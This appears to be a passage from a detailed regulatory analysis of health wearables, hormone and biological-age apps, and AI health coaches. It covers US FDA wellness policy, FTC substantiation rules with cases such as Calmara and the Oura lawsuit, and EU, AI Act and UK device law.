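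Even if an app is validated, the guidance sets no minimum accuracy. The imaginary app that tells every man he has 500 ng/dL could compare its results with blood tests and still report "76% accuracy". A competent reviewer should reject that evidence, but the app can launch without a reviewer seeing it.

The six conditions apply to non-invasive sensing, and a questionnaire is not obviously a sensor. CheckMyTest, which uses only a questionnaire to produce an estimate in ng/dL, might therefore fall outside the validation condition. That would not necessarily make the app exempt, because the FDA could still argue that an estimate in the units of a diagnostic test is not "unrelated to" diagnosis.

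A **progesterone curve** without units might avoid the validation condition, while one with an axis in ng/mL would probably trigger it. The curve's purpose is harder to classify, because the guidance does not list fertility among its wellness topics and the FDA already regulates Natural Cycles as a contraceptive. A curve meant only to help a woman understand her cycle has a better chance of qualifying as a wellness product than one that tells her when she can have unprotected sex.

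The policy excludes products intended to guide treatment decisions, so it would not cover the uses Clair has proposed in fertility treatment and hormone replacement therapy. It would also not cover the curve if it were marketed for managing polycystic ovary syndrome.

**Biological age.** A result such as "your body is 49" would probably qualify if the company linked it only to fitness and healthy habits. Doctors have no standard measure of biological age that the number could mimic, so the validation condition may not apply. A claim that the result detects heart disease or predicts survival from cancer would be medical.

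Converting a measurement into an age can also remove its clinical units. For example, a wearable that displayed an estimate of pulse-wave speed in metres per second would probably need validation, but one that converted the same estimate into a "cardiovascular age" might not.

| Output | Does it mimic a clinical value? | Probable position |
|---|---|---|
| Testosterone score | Probably not | Wellness product; validation condition may not apply |
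| Testosterone in ng/dL | Yes | Needs validation if it comes from a sensor; purpose still open to challenge |
| Progesterone curve | Yes, if it shows concentrations | Uncertain; medical if used for contraception or treatment |
| Biological age | Probably not | Wellness product if the company makes no disease claims |

This creates a poor incentive for developers with no evidence, who may avoid the validation condition altogether by choosing a private scale. Their estimates are then harder to check than those a developer with good evidence can give in familiar units.

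There is still a sensible reason to treat results with units differently. A person is more likely to rely on a reading of 634 ng/dL than on a score of 62 in place of a blood test, and a false glucose reading in mg/dL could lead someone to inject the wrong dose of insulin. But people can also act on a score without units. A man who scores 18 out of 100 for testosterone may worry or look for treatment, even though no doctor uses that scale.

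### Arguments over the policy

Supporters of the change can point to the many harmless products that a strict rule would affect. Clearance takes time and money, and most people who look at their resting heart rate are not trying to diagnose a disease. One WHOOP member asked why the FDA should have any say over information from a device the member had bought and chosen to wear. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said in January that companies could simply provide information without FDA regulation, according to Karow.

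Makary's distinction is too simple to explain the policy. A home blood pressure cuff also provides information, but the FDA regulates it. Under the guidance, regulation depends on the purpose of the information and how a company presents it.

Karow makes a better argument for leniency, which is that an approximate reading may help someone with hypertension if it prompts a proper test. This applies when the estimate is high, whether it is accurate or too high. A falsely low estimate gives no warning, and the FDA's original letter was mainly concerned with that error.

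Opponents of WHOOP's position can also point to competitors that followed the usual process. The FDA cleared Apple's hypertension alert in September 2025, after Apple submitted data on its accuracy. A company that offers a blood pressure estimate for wellness can now avoid that process, even though its app displays numbers and Apple's alert does not. Clearance still has some commercial value, because it lets Apple tell users that they may have hypertension, which a wellness product cannot do.

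Ahmed argued that regulation could slow innovation. Karow replied that medical-device companies have been innovating under the rules for decades. Both can be right, because clearance may delay a useful product and also expose a bad one. The stronger argument for the wellness policy is that many of these products do too little harm to justify the delay, but that depends on how people use the products and how often their results are wrong.

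The FDA could ask companies that show clinical values to publish the summary it may already request, including who took part and how large the errors were. This modest change would preserve most of the policy's benefits, since companies still would not need permission to sell their products, and it would let buyers and outside researchers judge the evidence. It would not solve the problem of scores without units unless the requirement covered them too.

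### AI health coaches

The January guidance does not specifically address AI, so developers are unsure how it applies to chatbots that interpret wearable data, the Congressional Research Service notes. Some cases are fairly clear. Roberts and Deoras say that software can qualify as a wellness product if it gives wellness advice based on readings from a separate glucose monitor. This could include telling a healthy person how lunch affected their glucose, but not recommending an insulin dose.

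A chatbot is harder to keep within these limits than an ordinary app. A developer can check every notification in a step counter before release, but can't check every answer a chatbot will write. If a user asks what a blood pressure reading of 138/88 means, the chatbot might say that this is hypertension and suggest a change in medication, even if the company advertised it only for fitness.

In August 2026, the FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use AI to generate content. It raises questions about how to judge their risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper is not guidance and does not change policy.

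The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices proposes assessing a function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. The levels of independence range from giving information, to telling someone what to do, to acting with or without supervision, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Functions for patients may need tighter controls than those for clinicians because patients are less likely to recognise a mistake, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

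A health coach could move between these levels within one conversation, from giving information ("Your resting heart rate rose last month") to giving an instruction that could be dangerous ("Stop taking your beta blocker"). A developer who tested only summaries of heart-rate data would learn little about the risk of such instructions.

The grades that ChatGPT gave Geoffrey Fowler's heart are hard to classify. A grade gives no direct instruction, but a wrong one could cause needless alarm or false reassurance. A useful framework would have to consider both the system's level of independence, which may be low, and the possible harm, which may be high.

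The paper also discusses testing a system's competence. For health coaches, tests could include asking the same question repeatedly, since a single acceptable answer would have missed the variation in Fowler's grades. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Monitoring could reveal rare errors that a small trial would miss, but the first users would face more of the risk. Monitoring would also have to detect people whom a chatbot had wrongly reassured, who may have no reason to complain.

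The consultation closed on 19 October with more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, supports assessing both independence and harm in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but asks the FDA to leave out software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. That would exclude many AI health coaches if their makers could keep them within the wellness exclusion. In discussions of mental-health technology, patient groups have asked for broader oversight of generative AI, according to MedTech Dive.

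A separate FDA pilot, TEMPO, already lets some AI products with openly medical purposes reach patients without the usual authorisation. The agency announced it in December 2025, before the discussion paper, and named the first participant in July 2026. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) explains that the agency does not intend to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, when companies offer their devices through a Medicare programme for chronic disease. The companies collect data on how the devices perform in use.

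The first participant was Dexcom, whose glucose-monitoring software gives patients AI-powered health guidance, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FDA announces first company to participate in health tech pilot* (2026). Four companies were participating by 21 August. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* lists the other three as SonderMind, with an app for depression and anxiety; Limbic, with an AI voice agent for therapy; and Cadence, with a tool that helps clinicians adjust blood pressure medication.

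TEMPO could provide better evidence on health coaches than the wellness policy does, because its participants have to collect data from patients. That evidence will be most useful if it includes a comparison group and records missed problems as well as improvements. Without a comparison group, an AI coach whose advice had no effect could look effective because a patient's blood pressure fell after a change in medication.

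The pilot may also bring unregulated estimates into medical care. The Congressional Research Service reports that TEMPO devices may rely on both regulated and unregulated wearables. If a treatment tool used blood pressure estimates from a wellness wristband, an error that the FDA had considered tolerable for tracking recovery could affect a patient's medication.

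## Consumer-protection law: what evidence an advertiser must hold

A company can sell a wellness app without showing the FDA that it works, but it needs evidence before it advertises the app as accurate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the main US law on advertising, can demand that evidence. The FTC does not approve ads in advance, so it normally asks only after it notices an ad.

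### The rule in three steps

The FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In their 2022 *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, FTC staff explain how they apply this prohibition to health products, including apps.

The first step is to work out what a reasonable customer would understand from an ad. FTC staff consider the whole ad, including the product's name, pictures and charts, and count both stated and implied claims. The company's intentions do not matter. If customers could reasonably understand the ad in two ways, the company needs evidence for both. One TestMaxxer claim, for example, is that its score "reflects your testosterone levels". A user could take this to mean that men with high scores have more testosterone than men with low ones, or that his own score will rise when his testosterone does. Testing several hundred men once each would support only the first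 meaning.

Second, the claim must be material, meaning it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC presumes that health claims are material. For example, few people would pay for a testosterone score if they knew it was unrelated to their testosterone level.

The third step is to check whether the company had "competent and reliable scientific evidence" before the ad ran. This means research that experts in the field have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as accurate. The research must also still support the claim when considered with other research on the subject. The FTC is stricter about claims that customers cannot check without a medical test, which include every hormone score.

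The guidance generally calls for randomised controlled trials to support claims of health benefits, such as a claim that an app raises testosterone. A claim that an app accurately estimates testosterone needs a comparison with blood tests instead, because it concerns measurement rather than the product's effects. A company must also have whatever level of evidence it says it has. Body Score AI's "92-95% accuracy" therefore requires a study that found those figures, although the company does not have to publish it.

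Some advertising lawyers think FTC staff demand too much evidence. Kelley Drye's *Misguided* argues that the guidance applies a standard meant for drugs to other products, and that the older standard was more flexible. Xlear, which sells a sinus product, went further and asked a federal court in Utah to declare that the FTC Act does not require advertisers to hold any evidence. It relied partly on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that told courts to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law.

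The judge dismissed Xlear's case as premature because the FTC was not taking action against the company. Gordon, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Xlear Challenge to FTC Health Claims Substantiation Standard Dismissed*, expect the same argument to be raised when the FTC next sues someone. The substantiation standard remains in place for now, but the FTC's guidance is not binding.

### Wellness apps and small print

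The FTC applies the same test to every health claim, however the FDA classifies the product, so an FDA decision not to enforce the device rules does not excuse a misleading ad. This partly closes the loophole for scores without units. A testosterone score out of 100 may avoid the FDA's validation condition, but its developer still needs evidence that the score is related to testosterone.

The rule is harder to apply to biological age, which has no reference standard. The FTC would first have to decide what "your body is 49" means to a buyer. If it means that the user's risk of death is similar to a typical 49-year-old's, the company would need to follow users for years to support the claim. WHOOP's claim that a lower WHOOP Age means "extending your prime" is about a benefit. Under the guidance, surveys of customers' experiences can never support such a claim.

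Disclaimers rarely correct a false headline claim. The guidance gives the example of a phone app advertised as treating acne with flashing lights. Just below that claim, in print of the same size, the app-store description states that the app is for entertainment and not for treating any condition. The disclaimer is prominent but still inadequate, because it contradicts the claim. A disclaimer can clear up an ambiguity, but if a significant minority of customers are still misled, the company has to change the claim.

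By that test, the disclaimer "not a medical device" does little to help a hormone app, because it describes the app's legal status and not its accuracy. "We have never compared this score with blood tests" would be much more useful.

### Calmara

The Calmara case shows how FTC staff judge a health claim based on photos. HeHealth, a San Francisco start-up, launched the app in March 2024. According to The 19th (2024), the company marketed it heavily to women, who could upload a picture of a partner's penis and receive a verdict of "Clear!" or "Hold!!!" on sexually transmitted infections (STIs). A disclaimer added that the partner was not necessarily free of all STIs.

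HeHealth claimed "up to" 94.4% accuracy for more than ten conditions, including syphilis, herpes and HPV. On 10 June 2024, the FTC formally demanded the company's evidence and information about its privacy practices. The next day, FTC staff sent HeHealth a notice that making health claims without scientific evidence is unlawful. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive ad, but after receiving the notice, HeHealth risked penalties of up to $51,744 for each further violation.

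In a closing letter of 11 July, staff at the FTC (2024) described several problems with HeHealth's main study:

- Some of the photos used to train and test the model came from people who had never had a diagnostic test.
- The test used relatively few images, so its results were imprecise.
- Four of the five authors were employees or paid consultants of HeHealth.
- The study covered four STIs, while the app claimed to detect ten or more conditions.

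The most basic problem is that a model trained to match photo labels assigned by eye, without a test, learns only to reproduce the labeller's judgement, which may be wrong.

Staff were also concerned about people with an infection but no symptoms, because the model looked for visible signs such as sores. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 partners have an infection, but only 20 of those 100 have visible signs. If the app flags 94% of the people with visible signs and clears 94% of everyone else, it clears about 76 of the 100 infected partners.

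| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, visible signs | 19 | 1 |
| Infected, no visible signs | 5 | 75 |
| Not infected | 54 | 846 |

Of the 922 people cleared, 76 (about 8%) are infected, so a "Clear!" verdict lowers the estimated chance of infection only from 10% to 8%. The app gives the right answer for 87% of people, fewer than the 90% it would get right by clearing everyone.

HeHealth agreed to withdraw Calmara and a related app by 15 July, refund US customers with unfulfilled purchases and delete customers' personal information. Its founders promised not to misrepresent the accuracy of any similar product. FTC staff then closed the investigation, partly because Calmara had few US users and sales. HeHealth was not fined, and FTC staff wrote in the letter that closing the case did not decide whether the company had broken the law.

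That makes Calmara weak as a legal precedent, but the episode shows how much a demand for evidence can achieve. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit observed that HeHealth basically had to shut down its business within a month. HeHealth had better evidence than most hormone apps, since it had a study and some STIs cause visible sores.

### Earlier cases

Regulators had brought similar cases against phone apps before general AI models made them so easy to build.

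| App and regulator | Claim | Problem with the evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MelApp and Mole Detective (FTC, 2015) | Photos of moles could reveal the risk of melanoma, even at an early stage | No adequate proof that the apps could detect melanoma | Initial settlements of $17,963 and $3,930; future detection claims require human clinical testing |
| Instant Blood Pressure (FTC, 2016) | As accurate as an arm cuff | Readings much less accurate than a cuff's | Judgment of $595,945, suspended because the company could not pay |
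| Cardiio and Runtastic (New York, 2017) | Accurate heart rate after vigorous exercise | No tests on people who had just exercised vigorously | Changes to advertising and clearer disclaimers |
| My Baby's Beat (New York, 2017) | Could turn a phone into a fetal heart monitor | No comparison with a real fetal monitor | Changes to advertising and clearer disclaimers |

The three New York settlements totalled $30,000, and the developers also had to improve their privacy policies. In the Instant Blood Pressure case, the FTC also alleged that the company's head had given the app a five-star review without revealing his connection to it.

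One FTC commissioner, Maureen Ohlhausen, dissented in the melanoma cases. She argued that health apps could help people with little access to care, and that the FTC should not demand too much evidence if developers are clear about the apps' limits. Her argument is reasonable for an app that reminds people to have their moles checked, but less persuasive for one that rates a mole as low risk, because the user may then not see a doctor.

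### Federal and state action in 2025 and 2026

The FTC does not appear to have brought any case in 2025 or 2026 over the accuracy of a wearable or an AI health app, but it has continued to pursue other health claims. Kelley Drye's *The FTC Takes a ShOt at Telehealth Program for Allegedly Deceptive Pricing* describes a $150,000 settlement with a telemedicine company over weight-loss claims and other practices. It was the first case with a health-claim count under the current chair, Andrew Ferguson, and the settlement's evidence requirement was more flexible than those in other recent orders. In August 2026, Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* listed the FTC's areas of focus as protecting children and teenagers, rental housing costs and "Made in the USA" claims. The work on children and teenagers included a final order against TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly help children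 grow.

The FTC also pursues exaggerated claims about AI. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026) counts three such cases filed since April 2025, none of them about health measurements. Two involved products that supposedly helped people make money. The third, against Workado, is more relevant here because it concerned an accuracy percentage. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but it had trained the detector on academic writing, and the FTC alleged that it was right only 53% of the time on general text. A health app tested on young athletes and sold to everyone could similarly be less accurate for general users than advertised.

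Texas reached a settlement in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, which had advertised a very low error rate for AI software that summarises hospital patients' records. The buyers were hospitals, though, not consumers.

Several well-known cases against health companies concern privacy or subscription renewals. In July 2026, the FTC sued Hims & Hers, a telehealth company, for allegedly sharing customers' health information with Meta and Snap without consent (CBS News, *FTC sues Hims & Hers, alleging it shared people's health data*, 2026). WHOOP and Oura both face lawsuits over automatic subscription renewals. These cases could cost the companies money, but they will not establish whether any health reading is right.

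### Private lawsuits

Customers have challenged accuracy more directly. *Lawsuit Says Fitbit Fitness Trackers Are Inaccurate* (Cipriani, 2016) reported on a class action over Fitbit's heart-rate sensor. The most relevant new case is against Oura, which has advertised sleep-staging accuracy of up to 95%. Madison Surber, who paid about $514 for an Oura Ring 4 in May 2025, sued in a California federal court on 20 August 2026, according to PPC Land. She wants to represent other buyers. Her complaint cites a study that found 53% accuracy over 45 nights, according to MedCity News' *Why Oura's Sleep-Tracking Lawsuit Is Really About Trust* (2026).

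Surber also argues that a ring cannot stage sleep because it measures neither brain activity nor eye movements. This argument is weaker because sleep stages affect the pulse, and a comparison with polysomnography can show whether software infers the stages well enough. Oura says that it developed its algorithm with more than 1,200 nights of data and that several independent studies support it.

Both percentages could be true if they measure different things. Suppose a ring sorts 100 windows of sleep into four stages and gets 79 right, a figure Oura used to advertise, according to Android Authority's *Oura's sleep tracking is under fire in a proposed class action lawsuit* (2026). If the company scores each stage separately as a yes-or-no question, each of the 21 mistakes counts twice, once against the stage the ring missed and once against the stage it wrongly reported. That makes 42 errors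 in 400 answers, or 89.5% accuracy. Accuracy for the best single stage could easily reach 95%. It is unclear whether Oura calculated its figure this way, but a buyer would probably assume that "95%" meant 95 windows out of 100.

*Major Class Action Lawsuit Filed Against Oura for False Advertising*, by Surber's lawyers at Clarkson Law Firm, compares the ring to a coin flip. Random guessing among four sleep stages would be right only about a quarter of the time, but 53% accuracy is still poor because always answering "light sleep" would be right almost as often.

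Shawn Collins, a consumer-protection lawyer quoted by MedCity News, points out that Oura tells customers the ring is less accurate than a clinical sleep study. He thinks this is why the complaint focuses on where the disclaimer appears. He expects the case to depend on whether Oura can support the 95% figure with peer-reviewed studies.

Private plaintiffs in California have a harder task than the FTC because they generally have to prove that a claim is false or misleading, not just that the company lacks evidence for it. Surber can point to an existing study, but a man who sued over a testosterone score that nobody had tested might have to pay for the first study himself.

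In KamberLaw's lawsuit against WHOOP, *Rowe v. Whoop, Inc* (2025), a customer says he chose the $359 annual membership over cheaper ones at $239 and $150 because WHOOP promised "medical-grade" blood pressure readings with it. The complaint relies heavily on the FDA's warning letter. As Karow explains the theory, if the feature was an unauthorised medical device, WHOOP could not lawfully sell it in California, and customers had paid extra for something illegal. The customer would not have to show that any reading was wrong to prove this.

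The FDA has since closed its own case, which helps WHOOP, but it did not say that the original version of the feature was lawful. There appears to be no ruling yet on the customer's claims.

A third lawsuit, filed in Illinois in May 2026, alleges that Garmin's Index S2 smart scale cannot measure body composition accurately (*Class Action Lawsuit Claims Garmin Index S2 Smart Scale Cannot Accurately Measure*).

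Competitors can also complain to the National Advertising Division, an industry body whose decisions companies follow voluntarily. In September 2026, after a challenge from the baby-monitor maker Owlet, it recommended that its rival Nanit change or drop several claims, including some about health and safety. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Smart Baby Monitor Challenged Messages Not Conveyed* (2026) adds that the division let some wellness claims stand because they did not convey the unsupported messages Owlet had alleged. This process can be quicker than a lawsuit, but it usually requires a competitor willing to bring a challenge, and makers of hormone apps without their own blood-test evidence have little reason to do so.

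### App-store rules

Apple and Google can reject an app before anyone buys it. Under its App Review Guidelines, Apple requires developers to disclose the data and methods behind accuracy claims about health measurements, and will reject an app if its accuracy or method cannot be validated. The guidelines forbid apps that claim to measure blood pressure, body temperature, blood glucose or blood oxygen using only the phone's sensors. Google Play prohibits misleading health functions, including apps that claim to measure blood oxygen without suitable hardware.

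As written, Apple's rule is stricter than the FDA's wellness policy because it applies to any accuracy claim about a health measurement and requires public disclosure. TestMaxxer promises "enhanced accuracy" from a selfie in its listing but gives no data, so it is unclear how the app meets the rule. Apple may have received more information privately, or it may regard the score as wellness advice and not a measurement. It is also unclear how NuraLogix's Anura complies, since it estimates blood pressure with a phone's camera, which is very close to one of the examples Apple gives of what it forbids.

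A listing in the App Store is therefore poor evidence that anyone has checked an app's numbers. Apple and Google also earn commission on many subscriptions sold through their stores, which gives them some reason to be lenient. A company can avoid store review by offering its test on a website, as Body Score AI does with its questionnaire.

### What "94% accurate hormone phase" would require

Clair claims 94.1% accuracy in identifying the phase of the menstrual cycle. The evidence it must hold for that claim depends on what buyers think the wristband does.

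| What a buyer might understand | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| It correctly identifies my cycle phase on 94% of days | Comparison with daily hormone tests in women whose data did not train the model |
| It tracks my hormone levels | Comparison with measured concentrations in women at the same point in the cycle |
| It warns me before my fertile window | Alerts sent in real time, with missed windows and false alarms counted |
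| It will help me get pregnant sooner | A randomised trial that counts pregnancies |

A good study for the first claim would fix the number of phases in advance and use the same wristband and software that customers will get. The people who determine each woman's phase from her hormone tests should not see the wristband's results. The participants should resemble the buyers, so the study needs enough women with irregular cycles and some cycles without ovulation. As a baseline, the company should report how well a calendar alone identifies the phase on the same days.

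The sample also has to be larger than it may seem, because one wrong ovulation date can make several days in a row wrong. It is therefore safer to count women than days. Clair's prototype test covered 127 cycles, or roughly 3,700 days. Treating every day as an independent test would give a margin of error of less than one percentage point, which could understate the real uncertainty.

Suppose accuracy varies between women with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in regular cycles and 15 in irregular ones. These are invented figures. With one cycle from each woman, a margin of error of 2 points would require

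(1.96 × 10 ÷ 2)² ≈ 96 women with regular cycles

(1.96 × 15 ÷ 2)² ≈ 216 women with irregular cycles

Clair tested just over 40 women. The FTC sets no minimum sample size, and a small study could support a more modest claim, such as "about 94% in an early test of 40 women, mostly with regular cycles". Even then, the guidance warns that customers often take words like "early" and "preliminary" as good news.

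Timing matters too. Good results from Clair's planned studies would support its later advertising, but not any ads that it had already run.

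## Rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia

In the United States, a company can sell a wristband that estimates blood pressure for "wellness" without clearance, as long as it has validated the estimates. The European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia also separate medical products from wellness products mainly by purpose. None of the three requires validation for wellness status, and they differ in how clearly their rules address blood pressure.

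### The European test of medical purpose

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, defines a medical device as a product that its maker intends for at least one "specific medical purpose". These purposes include diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease, and investigating a physiological process or state. The intended purpose is the one the maker states in the label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation.

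Almost any health tracker investigates a physiological process in the ordinary sense, so its classification depends heavily on the word "medical". Recital 19, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret the Regulation, adds that "software intended for life-style and well-being purposes is not a medical device", but it does not define lifestyle or well-being. A step counter is clearly not a medical device and an app that diagnoses melanoma is, but the recital is little help with a blood pressure reading that someone checks casually at home.

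Fertility products are easier to classify because the Regulation treats anything for the "control or support of conception" as a medical device, whether or not the user has a disease. Clair's progesterone curve would therefore be a device in the EU if the company promoted it to couples trying to conceive. Its status under US wellness guidance would be uncertain.

The EU also treats the risk of harm differently from the United States. In the United States, a product has to be low risk to qualify for the wellness policy, and the FDA argued that WHOOP's feature was not. In the EU, risk is not a criterion for deciding whether software is a medical device, according to the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), written by representatives of the member states. The maker considers risk only afterwards, to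 work out how strict the rules will be.

### Where the EU court has drawn the line

The leading case on body signals is *Brain Products*. Covington's *CJEU clarifies medical device borderline* (2012) describes the dispute. BioSemi, a Dutch company, sold ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. It sold the system to researchers studying healthy volunteers and stated that it was not for diagnosing or treating disease. Brain Products, a competitor whose similar equipment was certified for clinical use, argued that ActiveTwo needed certification too, because a doctor could use it for diagnosis.

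In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice sided with BioSemi, ruling that a product needs a medical purpose to be a medical device, even if it investigates a physiological process. The FDA argued nearly the opposite in 2025, when it said that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosis. The Advocate General, who advises the court, had suggested an exception for products that by their nature can only have a medical use, whatever the maker writes on the label. The court did not say whether it agreed.

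The Snitem case concerned software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. In its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), the court ruled that software is a medical device if it combines a patient's own data with information about drugs to detect dangerous doses or interactions, even if it never touches the patient's body. Software that only stores or transmits medical data is not a device. When a program has both kinds of function, only the medical part has to meet the device rules.

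Software that processes personal data is a medical device only if it has a medical purpose. A watch that calculates VO2max does more than store data, but it is not a medical device without such a purpose. Snitem mostly rules out the defence that an app "only provides information".

In July 2026, the court returned to the question in a case about blank identity wristbands for hospital patients. The manufacturer's advertising mentioned medication errors and patient safety, and a German fair-trading association argued that this made the wristbands medical devices. The court disagreed, according to Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026). To be a medical device, a product needs both a medical purpose in the manufacturer's description of its use and an objective ability to perform a medical function. The wristbands had neither, since they only identified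 people. General statistics in an advertisement are not decisive if they don't describe how to use the product.

A blood pressure wristband is harder to classify than an identity band because it is plausibly objectively able to serve a medical purpose. Its classification then depends on how the maker describes it. "One in three adults has high blood pressure" might count as background, whereas "spot high blood pressure early" describes a medical use.

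The ruling leaves some doubt about whether a company can stay outside the Regulation by avoiding medical language. If both elements are necessary, a company that promotes its wristband only for fitness should be outside it. But Osborne Clarke also concludes that deleting medical language will not take a true medical device outside the Regulation. These points are consistent if courts consider how a customer would understand the whole presentation, not just the label, and the judgment does require them to read the maker's material from the recipient's point of view. No court has yet applied this approach to a wellness wearable that shows a clinical number.

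### What changes when software becomes a device

European devices fall into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. The maker of class I software can generally declare for itself that the product complies. From class IIa upwards, a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess devices, has to check it before sale. Rule 11 of the Regulation sets the class for software:

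| Purpose of the software | Class |
|---|---|
| Informing decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, if such decisions could cause serious deterioration or surgery | IIb |
| The same, if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Monitoring physiological processes | IIa |
| Monitoring vital parameters, if changes in them could mean immediate danger | IIb |
| Any other medical purpose | I |

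The Medical Device Coordination Group lists blood pressure as a vital parameter, along with heart rate, breathing and temperature. An app that shows someone with hypertension one estimate each morning would probably be in class IIa, because it is not meant to detect emergencies. If it were meant to help people adjust their medication, class IIb would be more likely, because a wrong estimate could cause serious harm.

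A wristband sold for wellness needs no review under device law, but the same hardware sold for monitoring hypertension needs an outside assessment and clinical evidence. Companies therefore have a strong reason to avoid medical claims, and those that avoid them have little reason to collect clinical evidence.

The 2025 guidance revises the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), which gave invoicing and staff planning as examples of software with no medical purpose. The revision adds fitness apps to those examples. It keeps an example of a smartwatch app that is a medical device because it warns users of irregular heartbeats to detect arrhythmia.

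The revision's examples of class IIa products include a device that analyses physiological parameters, such as arterial stiffness, to prevent illness. This example is especially relevant to ageing scores because Oura's cardiovascular age is also an estimate based on arterial stiffness. Oura can argue that its purpose is to encourage healthy habits, not to prevent a particular illness, but the two purposes are similar. A testosterone score promoted for the gym is easier to defend as fitness software, even if the evidence for it is poor.

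The guidance is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Regulation means. A companion document from the same month clarifies the responsibilities of app stores and other online platforms for medical software (Osborne Clarke, *EU confirms app stores and developers are subject to medical device laws*, 2025). Those responsibilities would not apply to an app outside device law.

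### The reform of the Regulation

On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed a broad revision of the Regulation. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) lists its aims as simpler rules, more digital procedures, faster assessments and more clarity about devices that use AI. Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, adds that the proposal would lower the risk classes of some devices and end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates. A lower class could return some health apps to self-declaration, which would bring the requirements for medical apps closer to those for wellness apps.

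The European Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the full Parliament would vote in December. The member states reached a political agreement on their own version on 8 December, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). The rules will not change until the Parliament and the member states adopt the same text.

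Germany's TÜV-Verband, which represents testing companies, warned in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' position would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks. Its members earn money from such checks, so it is not neutral. Its concern is still valid for cuffless blood pressure measurement, because the most important errors appear weeks after calibration and a company has no commercial reason to look for them.

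### When the AI Act reaches a health app

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Their developers must manage risks, use suitable training data, allow for human oversight and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The accuracy requirement would help buyers of health apps, since many companies publish no error figures.

These duties do not apply to most wellness apps. AI in a health product is high-risk mainly when the product is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, which usually means class IIa or above. An AI model that estimates blood pressure for patients with hypertension would count as high-risk. TestMaxxer's selfie score probably would not by this route, even though it has much less evidence behind it, because the Act uses medical device law to set this boundary.

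The Act also has its own list of high-risk uses, which includes inferring emotions from biometric data. Physical states such as fatigue do not count as emotions, so a readiness score should fall outside this category. A stress score is less certain because it could describe either physical strain or a feeling. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and MHC's *Digital Health Mid-Year Review 2026* (2026) lists the limits of biometric data among the topics they cover.

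The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro* (2025) would move device law to a group of laws in the Act for which most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly, so the duties in their present form may never apply to medical devices.

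A single health chatbot can have several purposes. Sidley's *Is my product a medical device?* advises companies to assess each function of an AI tool separately. Storing and formatting information is usually administrative, while identifying a condition, calculating a risk or recommending treatment is more likely to be medical. A health coach could therefore begin to count as a medical device partway through a conversation, as it could under the US policy.

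### False claims outside device law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to products that medical device law does not cover. It prohibits misleading claims that are likely to affect a customer's decision, and it bans outright any false claim that a product can cure an illness. An app that advertised a "92% accurate" testosterone score with no study to support the figure would be an obvious target for enforcement.

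The US rule requires companies to have evidence before an advertisement runs. The EU directive lets national courts and authorities demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as false if the company cannot provide enough. In practice, a company with no data cannot defend its claim under either rule once someone asks for evidence. Each member state enforces the directive itself, so enforcement varies, and in some countries competitors and associations can sue. The hospital wristband case began when the German association sued a distributor under unfair-competition law, arguing that it had ignored its duties under device law.

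### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are based on the older EU directive, which the court interpreted in Brain Products and Snitem. Northern Ireland follows the EU's 2017 Regulation. The British definition of a medical device covers diagnosing, preventing, monitoring and treating disease, but does not separately mention prediction or prognosis. An app that forecasts illness is therefore more clearly covered in Northern Ireland than in Great Britain, although a British regulator could treat many forecasts as part of prevention or diagnosis.

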